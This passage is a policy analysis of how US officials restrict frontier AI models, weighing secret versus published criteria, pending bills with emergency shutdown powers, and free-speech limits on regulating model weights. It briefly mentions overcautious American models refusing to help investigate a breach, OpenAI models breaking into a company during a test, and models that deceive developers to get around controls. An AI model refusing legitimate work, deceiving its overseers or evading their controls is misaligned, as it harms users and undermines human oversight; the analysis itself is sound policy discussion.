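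The senators also asked what legal authority officials have to demand changes informally, under the implied threat of an export control, and how they record those demands. Private commitments like those that ended the June order can become a safeguard standard that applies to one company and that its competitors have never seen in full.

### The case for discretion

Emil Michael argued for speed in an October interview. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said the government needed no more than two hours to impose the June controls once Anthropic had declined to withdraw its model. He promised that the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". Writing a public rule usually takes months. If a jailbreak really did let anyone attack a hospital, even a few days' notice might be too long, and attackers would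 learn of the weakness from a public notice.

The technology also changes faster than regulations do. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The AI Diffusion Rule gives his view some support, since frontier models used far more compute than its threshold by the time BIS deleted it.

These are good reasons to keep some details secret and to allow emergency orders, but weaker reasons to hide the criteria. The NSA could classify its test problems and still publish a general description of what a model has to do to pass, as OpenAI does for its "Critical" rating. A published rule could also let officials act within hours and give their reasons afterward.

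Michael's remarks also raise doubts about how officials would use their discretion. When his interviewers asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were, and cited past limits on encryption exports. On that view, an export control is a penalty for refusing to cooperate. Neither criterion supports such a penalty, because a cooperative developer with a more dangerous model could escape it. Kessler, however, had told Congress that the same order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks. Given both explanations, a developer would not know whether better classifiers or better relations with the White House would help it avoid controls.

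### The case for published rules

If the criteria were published, a developer could test its model against them before launch, and a customer could judge how likely it was to lose access to the product. The senators warned that without published criteria, developers may delay releases and allies may switch to Chinese models.

Their evidence for this is thin. A Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices rise for many reasons. The senators also described a company that OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models refused to help. This example is a better argument against overcautious safeguards than against secret criteria, although the senators think secrecy makes developers overcautious.

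Equal treatment is a stronger argument for publishing the criteria. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. A company that cannot read the criteria cannot show that officials applied a stricter standard to it than to a rival.

Secret criteria also make favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The worry extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes a similar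 case in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

A published rule with vague wording, such as a ban on exporting "models that threaten national security", would leave officials with as much discretion as they have now. A useful rule would specify the dangerous tasks, how safeguards will be tested and how long officials have to decide. Developers might then build models that fall just short of the threshold, so officials would still need some power to act on dangers the rule missed.

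### What the proposals would change

Amodei combines the two criteria by proposing that the government be able to block models whose safety has not kept pace with their capability. The government would use this power after a third party had assessed the model.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on July 23. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses a compute threshold of more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Licensed private organizations would verify developers' compliance, and GAO would report every year on whether those organizations remained independent of the AI industry.

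The bill's emergency power is the part closest to the June order. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. These powers would cover the model's development, the company's internal use and sales to customers.

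A finding of catastrophic risk could rest on a model's abilities, its weak safeguards or both. But the standard would be much harder to meet than the one Lutnick faced in June. A narrow jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws would not meet it, and even a serious one might not if no catastrophe was close. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that officials would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report stolen weights, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. This requirement does not cover a customer's harmless jailbreak.

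In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill. Under the draft, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, and evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to revise that wording. Requiring a court hearing would protect developers from a repeat of what happened in June, but it could be slow in an emergency. The draft would also give the government a narrower power than Amodei has publicly asked for, since a model could cross a capability threshold and have poor safeguards without posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

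Anthropic seems to have resisted a stronger power elsewhere too. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. According to the report, Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their models' risks publicly but objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power.

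A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to comply.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Criterion |
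|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | The model passes a classified cyber threshold | Capability, for voluntary review only |
| Amodei's proposal | The government, after a third-party assessment | Capability has outrun safety and security | Both combined |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, in writing | Compute for coverage, overall risk for emergency orders |
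| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Overall risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | The model is too dangerous | Overall danger |

A standard of imminent catastrophe would miss two of the main reasons for restricting exports. A model that makes ordinary attacks easier may cause great harm without any single disaster, and a rival state can gain an advantage from a model that is entirely safe to use. Congress would therefore still have to decide whether BIS may keep restricting models by letter. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

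### Free speech and licensing

The First Amendment may limit any of these powers, depending on whether courts treat a model as speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues that courts should not treat weights as speech, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. A later essay in Lawfare applies similar reasoning to both criteria, arguing that Congress could restrict weights because they enable dangerous capabilities, or require safeguards on what a model produces, without unlawfully restricting expression.

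Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means that works. A ban on all foreign use would probably fail that test if a new classifier could solve the problem.

The encryption controls of the 1990s led to a similar dispute. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring him to get a license before publishing an encryption program's source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had too little protection against delay. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed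 its rules before the judges settled the question.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials must decide quickly, go to court to suppress a film, and bear the burden of proof. Vagle's approach would limit how officials apply whichever criterion they choose, without favoring either one. The June order would have failed all three *Freedman* requirements.

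These protections matter most for open weights, because publishing a file looks more like speech than selling a hosted service does. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The safeguard criterion carries a particular risk for free speech because it lets officials tell a developer which answers to block, whereas the capability criterion restricts a model for what it can do. Blocking answers that provide working cyberweapons is easy to defend, but officials could add political subjects to the list. Conner fears that an administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release. If the government had to publish its safeguard criteria, developers and users could see such a demand and challenge it in court.
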